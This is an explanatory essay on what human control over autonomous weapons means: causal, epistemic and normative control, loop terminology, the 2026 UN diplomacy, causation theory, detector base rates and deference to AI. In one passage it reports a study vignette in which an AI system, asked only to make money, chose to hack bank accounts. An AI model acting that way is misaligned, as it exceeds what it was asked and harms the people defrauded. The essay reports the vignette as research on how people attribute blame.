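# Causal, epistemic and normative control over weapons

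## What human control over weapons means and why it is disputed

Human control over weapons is a topic in the ethics and law of war, and has been central to diplomacy about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. It concerns how a person must be related to a weapon in order to direct its effects. For example, an officer launches a munition built to destroy radars. It flies to an area she has chosen and circles there for hours, comparing the radio emissions it detects with a stored library of radar signals. When it finds a match, it dives on the source and explodes. She has no link to it after launch. In the third hour, it destroys a radar. Whether she controlled that strike depends on what "control" means.

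In one sense she clearly controlled the munition, because the radar would still be standing if she had not launched it. This is causal control, which a person has when their action makes a difference to whether, when or where a weapon has its effect. Her control was rather coarse, because she determined only that an attack could happen in this area that afternoon. Whether it did, and exactly when and where, depended on the munition encountering a signal.

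If nobody had told her which signals the library contains or who else in the area was running a radar, her launch would have made the same difference, but she would have lacked epistemic control. A person has epistemic control when she knows enough about what the weapon will do, and in what circumstances, to decide whether to use it.

Suppose instead that she knew all of this, but the radar's crew surrendered two hours after launch and left it switched on. The surrender is a reason not to attack, but the munition cannot detect it and dives anyway. This case lacks normative control, which exists to the extent that a weapon's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and values, and would have been different if they had been different.

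### Weapons that select their own targets

The officer's munition is an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. A real counterpart is the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar munition. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) lists it beside the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980.

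Official definitions of autonomous weapons, several of which Sari compares, differ more in wording than in substance. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, both define them as weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from the United Nations talks in Geneva, adds the verb "identify". None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence, so a weapon that selects targets using only a receiver and a list of signals can meet them.

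The list is the munition's target profile, the set of sensor features that a weapon treats as signs of a target. Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. People set the profile beforehand, and the weapon looks for things that match it. In the officer's case, people chose which types of emitter to target, and the munition found one.

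This division of labour makes "selecting a target" ambiguous. If the phrase covers choosing a category of target as well as finding an instance of it, people do part of the selecting even when the weapon is fully autonomous. If it covers only finding the instance, the weapon does all the selecting, but only because the definition leaves out the human choice of category. Sari thinks a clear account of who does what matters more than the choice of verbs, and this seems right.

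The ambiguity has legal consequences. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that an operator must complete this check before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty applies to the particular object under attack, which neither the officer nor the munition has picked out at launch. If he is right, part of the duty remains unfulfilled during the hours when she can do nothing about it.

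### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often describe the human role by a person's place in a "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the American usage:

- A human is *in the loop* when the weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The US term for such weapons is "semi-autonomous", and it includes "fire and forget" missiles that steer themselves to a target a human has picked.
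- A human is *on the loop* when the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it.
- A human is *out of the loop* when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention by an operator.

The officer is out of the loop. With a data link and an abort button she would be on it.

These labels describe when a person acts and what she can do at that moment. They don't specify what she knows or what the weapon responds to, so they don't show which sense of control she has. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two analysts of military technology, of an operator whose only task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. This operator is in the loop and has full causal control, since no attack happens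 until she pushes the button, but she may not know what she is attacking.

Being on the loop can also give a person little real control. The Phalanx searches for targets, engages them and assesses whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input during the engagement. A sailor can halt it but has very little time to find a reason to. An officer who is out of the loop, by contrast, might have a recent, reliable survey showing that only enemy air-defence radars transmit in her area, and might have set her munition to expire after twenty minutes. She would know far more than the sailor about what her weapon was going to destroy.

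The line between the categories is also less sharp than the prepositions suggest. The think tank CNAS (2021) describes a US Army missile, ATACMS, designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles, each able to search for and attack armoured vehicles. A human selects a group of vehicles, and each submunition selects its own target within that group. The American definition classes this as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the group. The officer with the anti-radar munition selected an area and a type of signal, without knowing whether any such radar was there. The definition does not specify how loosely an operator may describe a "group" before she is no longer selecting targets.

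### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

In 2013 Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it as the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and thus morally responsible for them. They quote Kerstin Vignard, a UN disarmament researcher, on why the phrase caught on. She found "control" more precise than the ambiguous "loop" and less passive than "judgment", and said that "meaningful" emphasised the quality of the control.

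The adjective is also where the trouble started. Many people endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of which control is meaningful, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper to supply one. Being present in the loop is not enough, on their view. Nor is a substantial causal contribution through one's own intentional action, if the person cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or does not appreciate what the system can really do. (Their positive proposal has two conditions, tracking and tracing, which tie the weapon's behaviour to human reasons and its outcomes to a human being.)

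Other proposals define human control by when people make decisions. In their survey of earlier proposals, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Mark Roorda, who holds that NATO's existing targeting procedures preserve meaningful human control, since people plan the operation and choose the means. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro insist that a human operator must decide on each individual attack close to the time it happens. The officer could meet Roorda's standard, provided the planning was good, but she would not meet O'Connell's and Asaro's however good it was, because no person decided on the attack that took place in the third hour. The two sides can agree on everything the munition did, so facts about it will not settle their disagreement.

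The United States refers to human judgment rather than control. Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, including a determination that the use will be careful and lawful, but it does not require manual control of the weapon. The US government explained in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

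The officer could meet the American standard of "appropriate" human judgement by making a conscientious launch decision and still lack "meaningful" human control, on a strict reading of that phrase. She can do all her judging before launch, but control is a relation between her and the weapon, and it can lapse while the munition is still in the air. If control is purely causal, an operator who presses a button by reflex controls each shot without judging anything. Campaigners wanted "meaningful" to set a minimum level of control, whereas "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum.

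Still, the gap in practice is narrower than the dispute over terms suggests. The directive also requires training that lets operators understand the system's capabilities and limits, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, both of which bear on epistemic control. Testing must show that the weapon completes its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that if it cannot, it breaks off or seeks further input from the operator. A munition that loiters for hours with no link to its operator could only break off.

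The Defense Department last updated the directive in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service still listed that version as the latest on 26 March 2026, and Sari relied on it in a paper finished in August 2026 or later. Congress has required the department to report any change within 30 days. In July, Tan (2026) called for an update to the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

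### Control and responsibility

Much of the interest in control comes from a worry about responsibility gaps, in which an autonomous weapon causes a harm that seems to call for someone to answer for it, but no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Article 36's principle connects control to responsibility with the word "thus", which suggests that whoever keeps control therefore keeps responsibility.

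Control concerns how the officer stood in relation to the munition before and during the strike, while responsibility concerns whom others may blame, punish or make pay for it afterwards. If a government made launching officers liable for everything their munitions hit, the officers would not know any more about their target libraries as a result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability needs only a fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state that is determined to hold someone criminally responsible, whether or not that person had the relevant control, may end up with charges that are unfair and hard to prove. Conversely, a soldier who launches a weapon with full knowledge, but at gunpoint, has a good deal of control over it and probably an excuse.

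### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an outcome. In 2023 they instructed a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty.

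The group worked from a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. By September 2025 delegates were debating the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records. The phrase combines the American vocabulary with the campaigners' but drops "meaningful". The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the group's last session includes a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

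That session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a transcript of the Thursday meeting, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch had deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded to them like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening because many delegations regarded them as a package.

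The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. The report contains a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures for putting that requirement into practice. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. In den Bosch presented the report the week after its adoption to the committee preparing the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties.

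At the preparatory meeting, Russia and Austria both supported human control over weapons but drew opposite conclusions about new rules. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law of war, but said that each state should decide its forms and methods and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria said that humans must always remain in control, complained that the text fell well below its expectations, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Their disagreement suggests that endorsing the phrase "human control" does not by itself commit a state to much.

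The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Two days in, the ICRC was still urging states to preserve "meaningful human control" in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue for two more years.

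Settling the exact verb took most of the night. Løvold (2026) describes how the drafts changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter report from an advocacy group that favours a treaty. At about two o'clock the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. An Associated Press account, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms the word "elaborate" and the target date of 2028, and notes that states did not commit to binding rules. Whether the instrument will have legal force is therefore undecided, and the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that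 governments should be ready to consider a process outside the convention.

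## Causal control: making the weapon act

The officer had causal control because her launch made a difference. The American philosopher David Lewis developed this idea into a theory of causation in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a version in which one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. To apply the test, we imagine the world unchanged until just before the launch, then ask what would have happened if she had not launched. Lewis rules out reasoning backwards about why she might have held off (perhaps because there was no radar to attack), since that would link her launch to things it did not cause.

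The munition might have found nothing, so the test also needs a version for chancy events. In Lewis's version, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. For example, a bomb might be wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how likely it is to explode. Someone who turns the dial up and gets an explosion has helped to cause it, even though the bomb might have exploded at the lower setting. An officer who doubles the area that a munition searches similarly raises the chance of a strike.

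James Woodward, a philosopher of science, works with variables instead of single events. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets X from outside without affecting Y by any other route. Suppose a signal from headquarters fires a weapon and also lights a lamp on an operator's desk, and she presses a button whenever the lamp lights. Her presses and the firings coincide for years. But she has no causal control over the weapon, because it would still fire if someone held her hand still, and pressing the button with the lamp off would not fire it.

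### When the weapon would have fired anyway

In a variant of this case, a second officer waits on the next hill with an identical munition and orders to launch if the first does not. The first officer launches, the second stands down, and her munition destroys the radar. If the first officer had not launched, the second would have destroyed it instead. The simple test therefore implies that the first officer did not cause the strike, which is absurd, because she was the only one who attacked.

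Lewis tried to repair his theory by looking for a chain of dependence between the launch and the strike. The strike depends on her munition being in the air, because by then her colleague has stood down, and the munition is in the air because she launched it. The repair fails if both officers launch and her munition arrives moments before his. If hers were removed at any point in its flight, the other would still destroy the radar, so the radar's destruction never depends on it. Lewis tried several further repairs, but cases like this one remained the most serious problem for his theory.

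Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a newer method, which holds some facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. *AUDITA* (2026) applies it to accidents involving several autonomous systems, after discarding any command whose effect never reached the outcome. This excludes the second officer's launch. If we then hold fixed the fact that her munition did not hit a working radar, and remove the first officer's launch, the radar survives. The method therefore identifies the first officer's launch as the cause of the strike, as any onlooker would have.

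She controlled when the radar was destroyed and by whose munition, but not whether it was destroyed. If she had seen an ambulance park beside the radar and held back to spare the ambulance, her colleague would have launched anyway. A person can therefore cause an outcome without controlling whether it happens.

The backup can also be the weapon itself. Suppose the launcher will release the munition automatically at two o'clock, and the officer presses the button one second before. Her press caused the launch, but only made it happen a second earlier. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a similar case, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay, not the fire.

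If the launcher would have held fire on her order, she did control whether it fired, though through the hold command rather than the button. In Lewis's example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers advance because of the major, since a different order from him would have changed what they did and a different order from the sergeant would not. An operator whose commands override the automatic timer is in the major's position. If nothing she can do will stop the launch, control over whether it happens has passed to whoever set the timer.

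### How much a button settles

Causes also differ in how finely they shape their effects. In Woodward's example, a radio's on-off switch determines only whether there is sound, while its tuning dial determines which of many stations the listener hears. He calls the dial the more specific cause because more of its settings lead to different results.

We can measure specificity in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits. A button with two positions can therefore carry at most one bit, however important the thing it controls.

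Suppose that 64 emitters in the officer's area match the library and that the munition is equally likely to hit any of them. Singling one out takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits. If her button let her choose whether to send the munition to the northern or the southern half of the area, with 32 emitters in each, she would supply one bit and leave five undetermined. Her actual button determines only whether the munition flies. Once it is flying, all six bits still depend on the munition's search and on which crews happen to be transmitting.

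Real emitters are not equally likely to be hit, and the number of bits doesn't reflect how much each choice matters. Choosing whether to launch takes one bit and may decide whether anybody dies, while choosing among 64 similar radars takes six bits and decides only which one is lost.

The officer can also supply bits without touching the button. If the emitters are spread evenly over eight sectors, choosing a sector supplies three bits. If each sector holds four types of radar, two of each, choosing a type supplies two more and leaves two candidates. An operator who approves or rejects each shot a machine proposes supplies at most one bit per shot, and less if she nearly always approves.

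Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the share of an outcome that comes from such an operator as $H(Z|Y)/H(Z)$, where $Z$ is whether the weapon engages an object, $Y$ is the machine's classification of it, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The share is zero if the classification fully predicts the engagement, and one if the two are unrelated. For instance, if the machine labels half of all objects as targets and the operator departs from its label one time in twenty, her share is about 0.29. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major functions, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading.

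The model assumes stable conditions and an operator who knows the machine's general capabilities, and it leaves out timing, but I worry more about what a high score means.

An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get the maximum score of 1, but one who carefully checked every case and agreed with an excellent machine would score close to 0.

### Who sets off the mine

Landmine treaties already sort weapons by who triggers them. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that will incapacitate, injure or kill, and it forbids its parties ever to use one. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines these mines as "primarily designed" to explode this way, and restricts them without banning them all. The Protocol puts hand-placed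 munitions that someone sets off manually or by remote control, or that explode after a set time, in a separate category, "other devices".

The Claymore is a charge that sprays steel balls in one direction. The Mine Ban Convention prohibits it as an anti-personnel mine if a tripwire fires it, but not if a soldier fires it by command.

This gives lawyers a test they can mostly apply by examining the fuse, without establishing what anyone knew. The test also protects people. A soldier who lays a mine is a cause of the death of a farmer who steps on it ten years later, but no soldier's action at that moment decides whether the farmer dies. A command-detonated charge goes off only when someone acts, so it does not go on killing after the soldiers have left.

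However, the trigger test misses a good deal. A soldier can fire a Claymore at a noise in the dark with no idea who made it. A time bomb is not a mine under either treaty, although nobody decides anything about the people beside it when it explodes. Amended Protocol II itself goes beyond the trigger in places. It lets soldiers leave a tripwired Claymore without the usual fencing and marking for up to 72 hours if their unit stays close by and monitors the area to keep civilians out, a condition that concerns what the soldiers can see and prevent.

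The officer's munition is not legally a mine, but the people it attacks set it off, much as a footstep sets off a mine. Asking who triggers the weapon therefore does not distinguish a fuse that responds to any footstep from a receiver that responds only to a few kinds of radar.

### Commanding through a machine

Unlike a command-detonated charge, the munition also finds the target. Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that holding commanders responsible for an autonomous weapon's attacks would mean holding them responsible for decisions they did not control. He accepts that a commanding officer remains responsible for using a merely unpredictable weapon, as with long-range artillery, but he sees a problem when the machine chooses its own targets.

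The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 with a demanding definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't. If she orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a compound at a set time, she controls the bombing, even though the machine does everything after the order.

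Suppose instead that she orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and it bombs one. Himmelreich concedes that she did not control that particular bombing, because in similar situations the same order would have led to a different target or to none. But she did control the broader outcome that a weapon was at large which might bomb something. He compares her to a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies, though not which one, and this control is part of what makes him responsible.

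The comparison makes the commander's control look greater than it is. The killer's act guarantees a death, whereas the patrol order guarantees only that the weapon is deployed, after which it may bomb some target or none. She therefore robustly controls whether there is a risk, but the size of that risk depends heavily on how other people built the weapon. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the real problem is the level of risk, and that such machines should be built to keep it morally acceptable.

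The officer with the anti-radar munition may be more like the killer or more like the commander, depending on which radars are in the area. If several matching radars transmit there all afternoon, her launch will destroy one of them in nearly every similar situation, so she controls that outcome by Himmelreich's standard. If the area may contain no matching radars, she controls only whether a search takes place.

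So the machine's selection does not break the link between the order and its effects. Orders to human soldiers also pass through someone who makes choices. But the machine's selection does weaken the link between the order and any particular target. Woodward observes in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* that people tend to regard a causal claim as defective if it would have failed under slightly different conditions. "Her launch destroyed this radar" is such a claim, because the munition might have hit another radar if this one's crew had stopped transmitting for ten minutes. "Her launch destroyed a radar" would hold under a much wider range of conditions.

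Experiments on ordinary judgement suggest the same. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people rate causes from 0 to 100 in stories about a bank theft. When a user told an AI system to make money by hacking accounts, participants gave the user 82 and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, the user's rating fell to 51 and the AI's rose to 80. The officer's rating would probably fall by less, because she wanted something destroyed from the start, while the user in the second story made an innocent request.

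### A condition that almost everyone meets

Causal control is necessary because without it, nothing a person knows or decides can affect what the weapon does. An operator whose button is disconnected has no influence over the weapon, even if she has perfect information and excellent judgement.

But causal control is very easy to have. On Lewis's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, every event on which an outcome depends is equally a cause of it. The technician who fuelled the munition therefore helped cause the strike, and the officer's launch would have been a cause even if she had hit the button by accident when a door slammed. The radar's crew also helped cause the strike by switching on their transmitter. If they had left it off, the munition would have flown on, so they affected whether, when and where it struck. In the third hour they had more causal control over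 the munition than the officer did.

Counting only people whose job it is to direct the weapon would exclude the crew, but on the basis of duties rather than causes. People do the same when flowers die for lack of water and they blame the gardener, whose job was to water them, and not the Queen, although the flowers would have lived if either had watered them. A more direct difference between the officer and the crew is that she knew her action would send an explosive after a radar, while they had no idea that theirs would bring the explosive down on them.

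## Epistemic control: knowing what the weapon will do

Epistemic control takes more than knowing that the munition will go after a radar. To decide whether to launch, the officer needs to know about four matters:

- the target: what the munition will hit, and whether that object is a lawful target
- the surroundings: who is nearby, and what else in the area gives off similar signals
- the weapon's behaviour: which signals the library contains, how close a match must be, and what the munition does if it finds none
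- the time and place of the explosion

An officer can predict what the munition will hit only if she knows both the library and the area. How much she needs to know also depends on the decision. She needs to know exactly where the munition will explode beside a town, but not over an empty desert.

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she was aware of what she was doing, or ought to have been. They call this the "epistemic condition". Epistemic control, however, requires that she actually was aware. The philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read the journal article that warned against it. Many people would blame him, but he did not know what the oxygen would do. An officer who skipped the briefing on her munition's library may also be to blame for what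 it hits, but she lacked epistemic control.

The knowledge must also guide the choice. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopper's does not, the mistake is in what he did. Anscombe calls the shopper's kind of knowledge practical. An enemy analyst who has stolen the munition's library may predict its dives better than the officer can, but he has only the detective's kind of knowledge, because what he knows does not shape what the munition is sent to do.

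Anscombe also held that people know what they are doing only under some descriptions. The officer may know that she is destroying a radar without knowing that she is destroying the radar beside the clinic.

### Knowing the type but not the object

Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) quotes the ICRC's observation that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", nor exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. The ICRC regards this as a defining feature of autonomous weapons. The user knows only the type of target the weapon will look for.

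An individual target has features that its type lacks. The officer can establish from her desk that radars of a certain model are military equipment, but she cannot check whether a school stands next to the radar the munition will hit unless she knows which radar that is.

Knowing a target's type is enough when all targets of that type are alike in the ways that matter. The ICRC relies on this in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) when it asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a target when it carries soldiers and stops being one when it goes back to carrying commuters, so an officer learns very little from knowing that an object is a bus. She learns much more from knowing that an object is a military radar, but still nothing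 about who or what is near it.

The Geneva expert group made a related distinction on 4 September 2026, a few hours before it adopted its report. Delegations had asked what "specific group of targets" meant in the paragraph that characterises lethal autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that it means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have only set a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

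On this reading, "any radar in the library, anywhere in this area" is a class, not a group. The American definition left open how loosely an operator may describe a group, but this reading requires her to have found the group, not just given a description that something might fit.

However, the chair's line depends on who determined the targets, which can differ from what anyone knows about them. A commander who orders a strike on "the column on the northern road" has determined a specific group, even if nobody has checked whether three of its twenty trucks are ambulances. An officer who specifies only a class of radar still knows which object her munition will hit if a fresh survey shows exactly one match in her area.

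### Predictability and understandability

People can know what a system will do without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. People can also know how a system works without being able to predict what it will do. A gambler can understand the physics of a roulette wheel and still not know where the ball will stop.

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, centers on the distinction between understandability and predictability. Understandability is the extent to which a given person can understand a given system. Holland Michel divides predictability into two kinds. A system is technically predictable if it performs in the field as well as it did in testing, and operationally predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its individual actions.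 In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues treat predictability as the question of what a system will do. They count unforeseen successes as part of the problem along with unforeseen errors, because nobody could have predicted either.

The anti-radar munition could score well on two of these measures and badly on the third. Its engineers may understand every component, and it may match signals as reliably over the battlefield as on the test range. But its individual dives depend on which crews happen to be transmitting, so its operational predictability is low. A smaller search area would make it more predictable, while better engineering would help little.

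Understanding a weapon matters even after it has passed its tests, because it may be used in conditions that differ from them. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), gives the example of a system that has learned to attack military trucks from pictures of them covered in snow, and might then attack a civilian truck under a white sheet. Another system, trained to recognise riflemen, might have learned to look for people holding anything long and thin, including umbrellas or crutches. Either system could pass every test whose images resembled its training data. Someone who understood what the system was responding to would know which new situations to worry about.

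Article 36 asks that users have a "sufficient functional understanding" of the weapon and of the place where they use it, so that they know what will trigger an application of force. An officer can have this without an engineer's understanding of the weapon. Article 36 adds that the understanding should concern concrete rather than abstract circumstances of use. An officer can meet this requirement fairly easily for the anti-radar munition, since only a few kinds of radio signal can trigger it.

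Knowing what a weapon will do may be harder when the weapon is a network. The characterisation that the Geneva group adopted covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a system of linked sensors and weapons, which component spots a candidate target, which validates it and which fires may all change with circumstances. An officer who launches an attack through such a network may not know which sensor will supply the evidence, and so may not know what can fool it.

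### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that an area contains 1,000 objects, 10 of them lawful targets, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. On average it raises $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ true alarms and $0.05 \times 990 = 49.5$ false ones. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 49.5} \approx 0.16.$$

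If the munition meets these objects in random order and dives at the first alarm, it has roughly a one-in-six chance of hitting a lawful target. An officer who knows only the manual's figure of "95% accurate" will badly misjudge what her launch is likely to do. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of the objects in this area correctly.

False alarms outnumber true ones because lawful targets are rare. An alarm is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that an object is a lawful target by $0.95/0.05 = 19$, but here the odds start at 1 to 99. If half of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The officer can therefore make the alarms much more reliable by choosing an area where a larger share of the objects are lawful targets, without changing the weapon.

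Improving the detector instead is difficult. For 90% of its alarms to be right in the original area, it would have to mistake only about one unlawful object in 940 for a target, instead of one in 20. Requiring a second detector of the same quality to agree before the munition dived would raise the share of correct alarms from 16% to about 78%, provided that the two made their mistakes independently. The second detector would add nothing if both mistook the same weather radars for targets.

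The proportion of lawful targets depends on the surroundings, so testing on a range cannot reveal it. Someone has to find out what is in the area.

### Gunners do not know where each shell will land

Armies have always used weapons whose exact effects nobody could foresee. A gunner who fires at a crossroads does not know where each shell will land, but few people say she lacks control of her gun. If that much ignorance is acceptable in artillery, it seems unfair to object to it in a munition that searches for radars.

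The gunner does know how her shells scatter, though. Suppose that half of them land within a distance $c$ of the aim point and that they scatter equally in every direction, following a bell curve. The share that lands further away than $r$ is then $2^{-(r/c)^2}$. If $c$ is 50 metres, one shell in 16 lands more than 100 metres off, and one in 512 lands more than 150 metres off. (Real shells scatter more along the line of fire than across it, so the exact formula is more complicated, but the same reasoning applies.) She can therefore say how likely the next shell is to land as far away as a school 150 metres from the aim point, even though she can't say where it will land. That may be enough to decide whether to fire.

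Testers can produce similar figures for an autonomous munition. If it makes no wrong dives in 300 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of wrong dives is below about 1%. But this holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If the munition flies over a port full of ships whose radars were not included in the tests, the 1% bound does not apply, and the testers have no other figure to replace it.

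Guns can also end up operating outside the conditions they were tested in, for example when a barrel wears out or someone enters the wrong coordinates. So the objection is right that autonomy does not separate acceptable from unacceptable ignorance. The difference depends on whether the user has a trustworthy estimate of the weapon's errors in the place where she means to use it. An officer with a well-tested munition over a well-surveyed area may have more epistemic control than a gunner firing at coordinates read out over a bad radio link.

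Still, such estimates will probably be harder to get for weapons that recognise targets, for two reasons. First, the enemy can change the signals a detector receives, by using decoys or imitating civilian transmissions, but has little influence over how shells scatter. Second, recognition mistakes tend to repeat. If one entry in the library also matches a common weather radar, every munition that carries the library will share the fault, so firing ten of them will not average out the error.

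### How well people predict machines

Users may be bad at anticipating a system even when it behaves regularly. *Human control redressed* (Serhiy Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people predict the performance of an AI system and of other people on the same task, which requires skill and effort. Participants were worse at predicting the AI, were unaware of the difference, and overestimated how good their predictions were.

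The overconfidence is the more worrying result for weapons. An officer who knows that she cannot predict what her munition will do can hold fire, shorten its flight or ask for more tests, but one who wrongly believes that she can predict it has no reason to. However, the participants were not trained operators. Months of practice with feedback would presumably improve an operator's predictions, though least in conditions that the training left out.

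One likely explanation is that people predict others by imagining themselves in their place. Someone who can do long division can usually add, so we expect a person who has shown the harder skill to have the easier one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of inference using about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about whether a language model would answer one question after seeing it answer another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to trust them with, because their good answers to other questions had made people too confident. Similarly, people might expect a target-recognition system that can pick out a camouflaged launcher at dusk to tell a school bus from a troop carrier at noon, and the system might fail to do so.

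### When to defer to the system

The officer cannot check everything herself, and the system is sometimes more accurate than she is. A receiver, for example, can distinguish radar signals that no human could tell apart by ear. Deciding when to defer to the system is part of the general problem of when to trust experts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out two answers.

The first answer is preemption, in which the authority's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. Its defenders argue that if a system has a better track record than the user, she can expect to make more mistakes when she lets her own opinion change its verdicts. The second answer, which Lange prefers, is to treat the verdict as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. He worries that preemption would have people give up their own reasons in favor of an unexplained output from a system that gives no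 sign of uncertainty when it is wrong.

The base-rate example seems at first to favour Lange, because an officer who let the alarm replace what she knew about the area would be 95% confident in a verdict that is right 16% of the time. But a defender of preemption can reply that a detector whose alarms are usually wrong in that area is no authority on lawful targets there, whatever its record elsewhere. Both sides therefore need a track record from conditions like the present ones.

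Lange's positive proposal is that the user should defer to a system with a well-established advantage unless one of four things defeats the deference. Each has a counterpart in the officer's case:

| What defeats deference, according to Lange | What it might be for the officer |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system | Engineers tested the library in a desert, and she is launching over a port |
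| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The last two munitions from this batch hit weather radars |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | A signals analyst identifies the emitter as air-traffic control |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | A patrol reports that refugees are sheltering beside the antenna |

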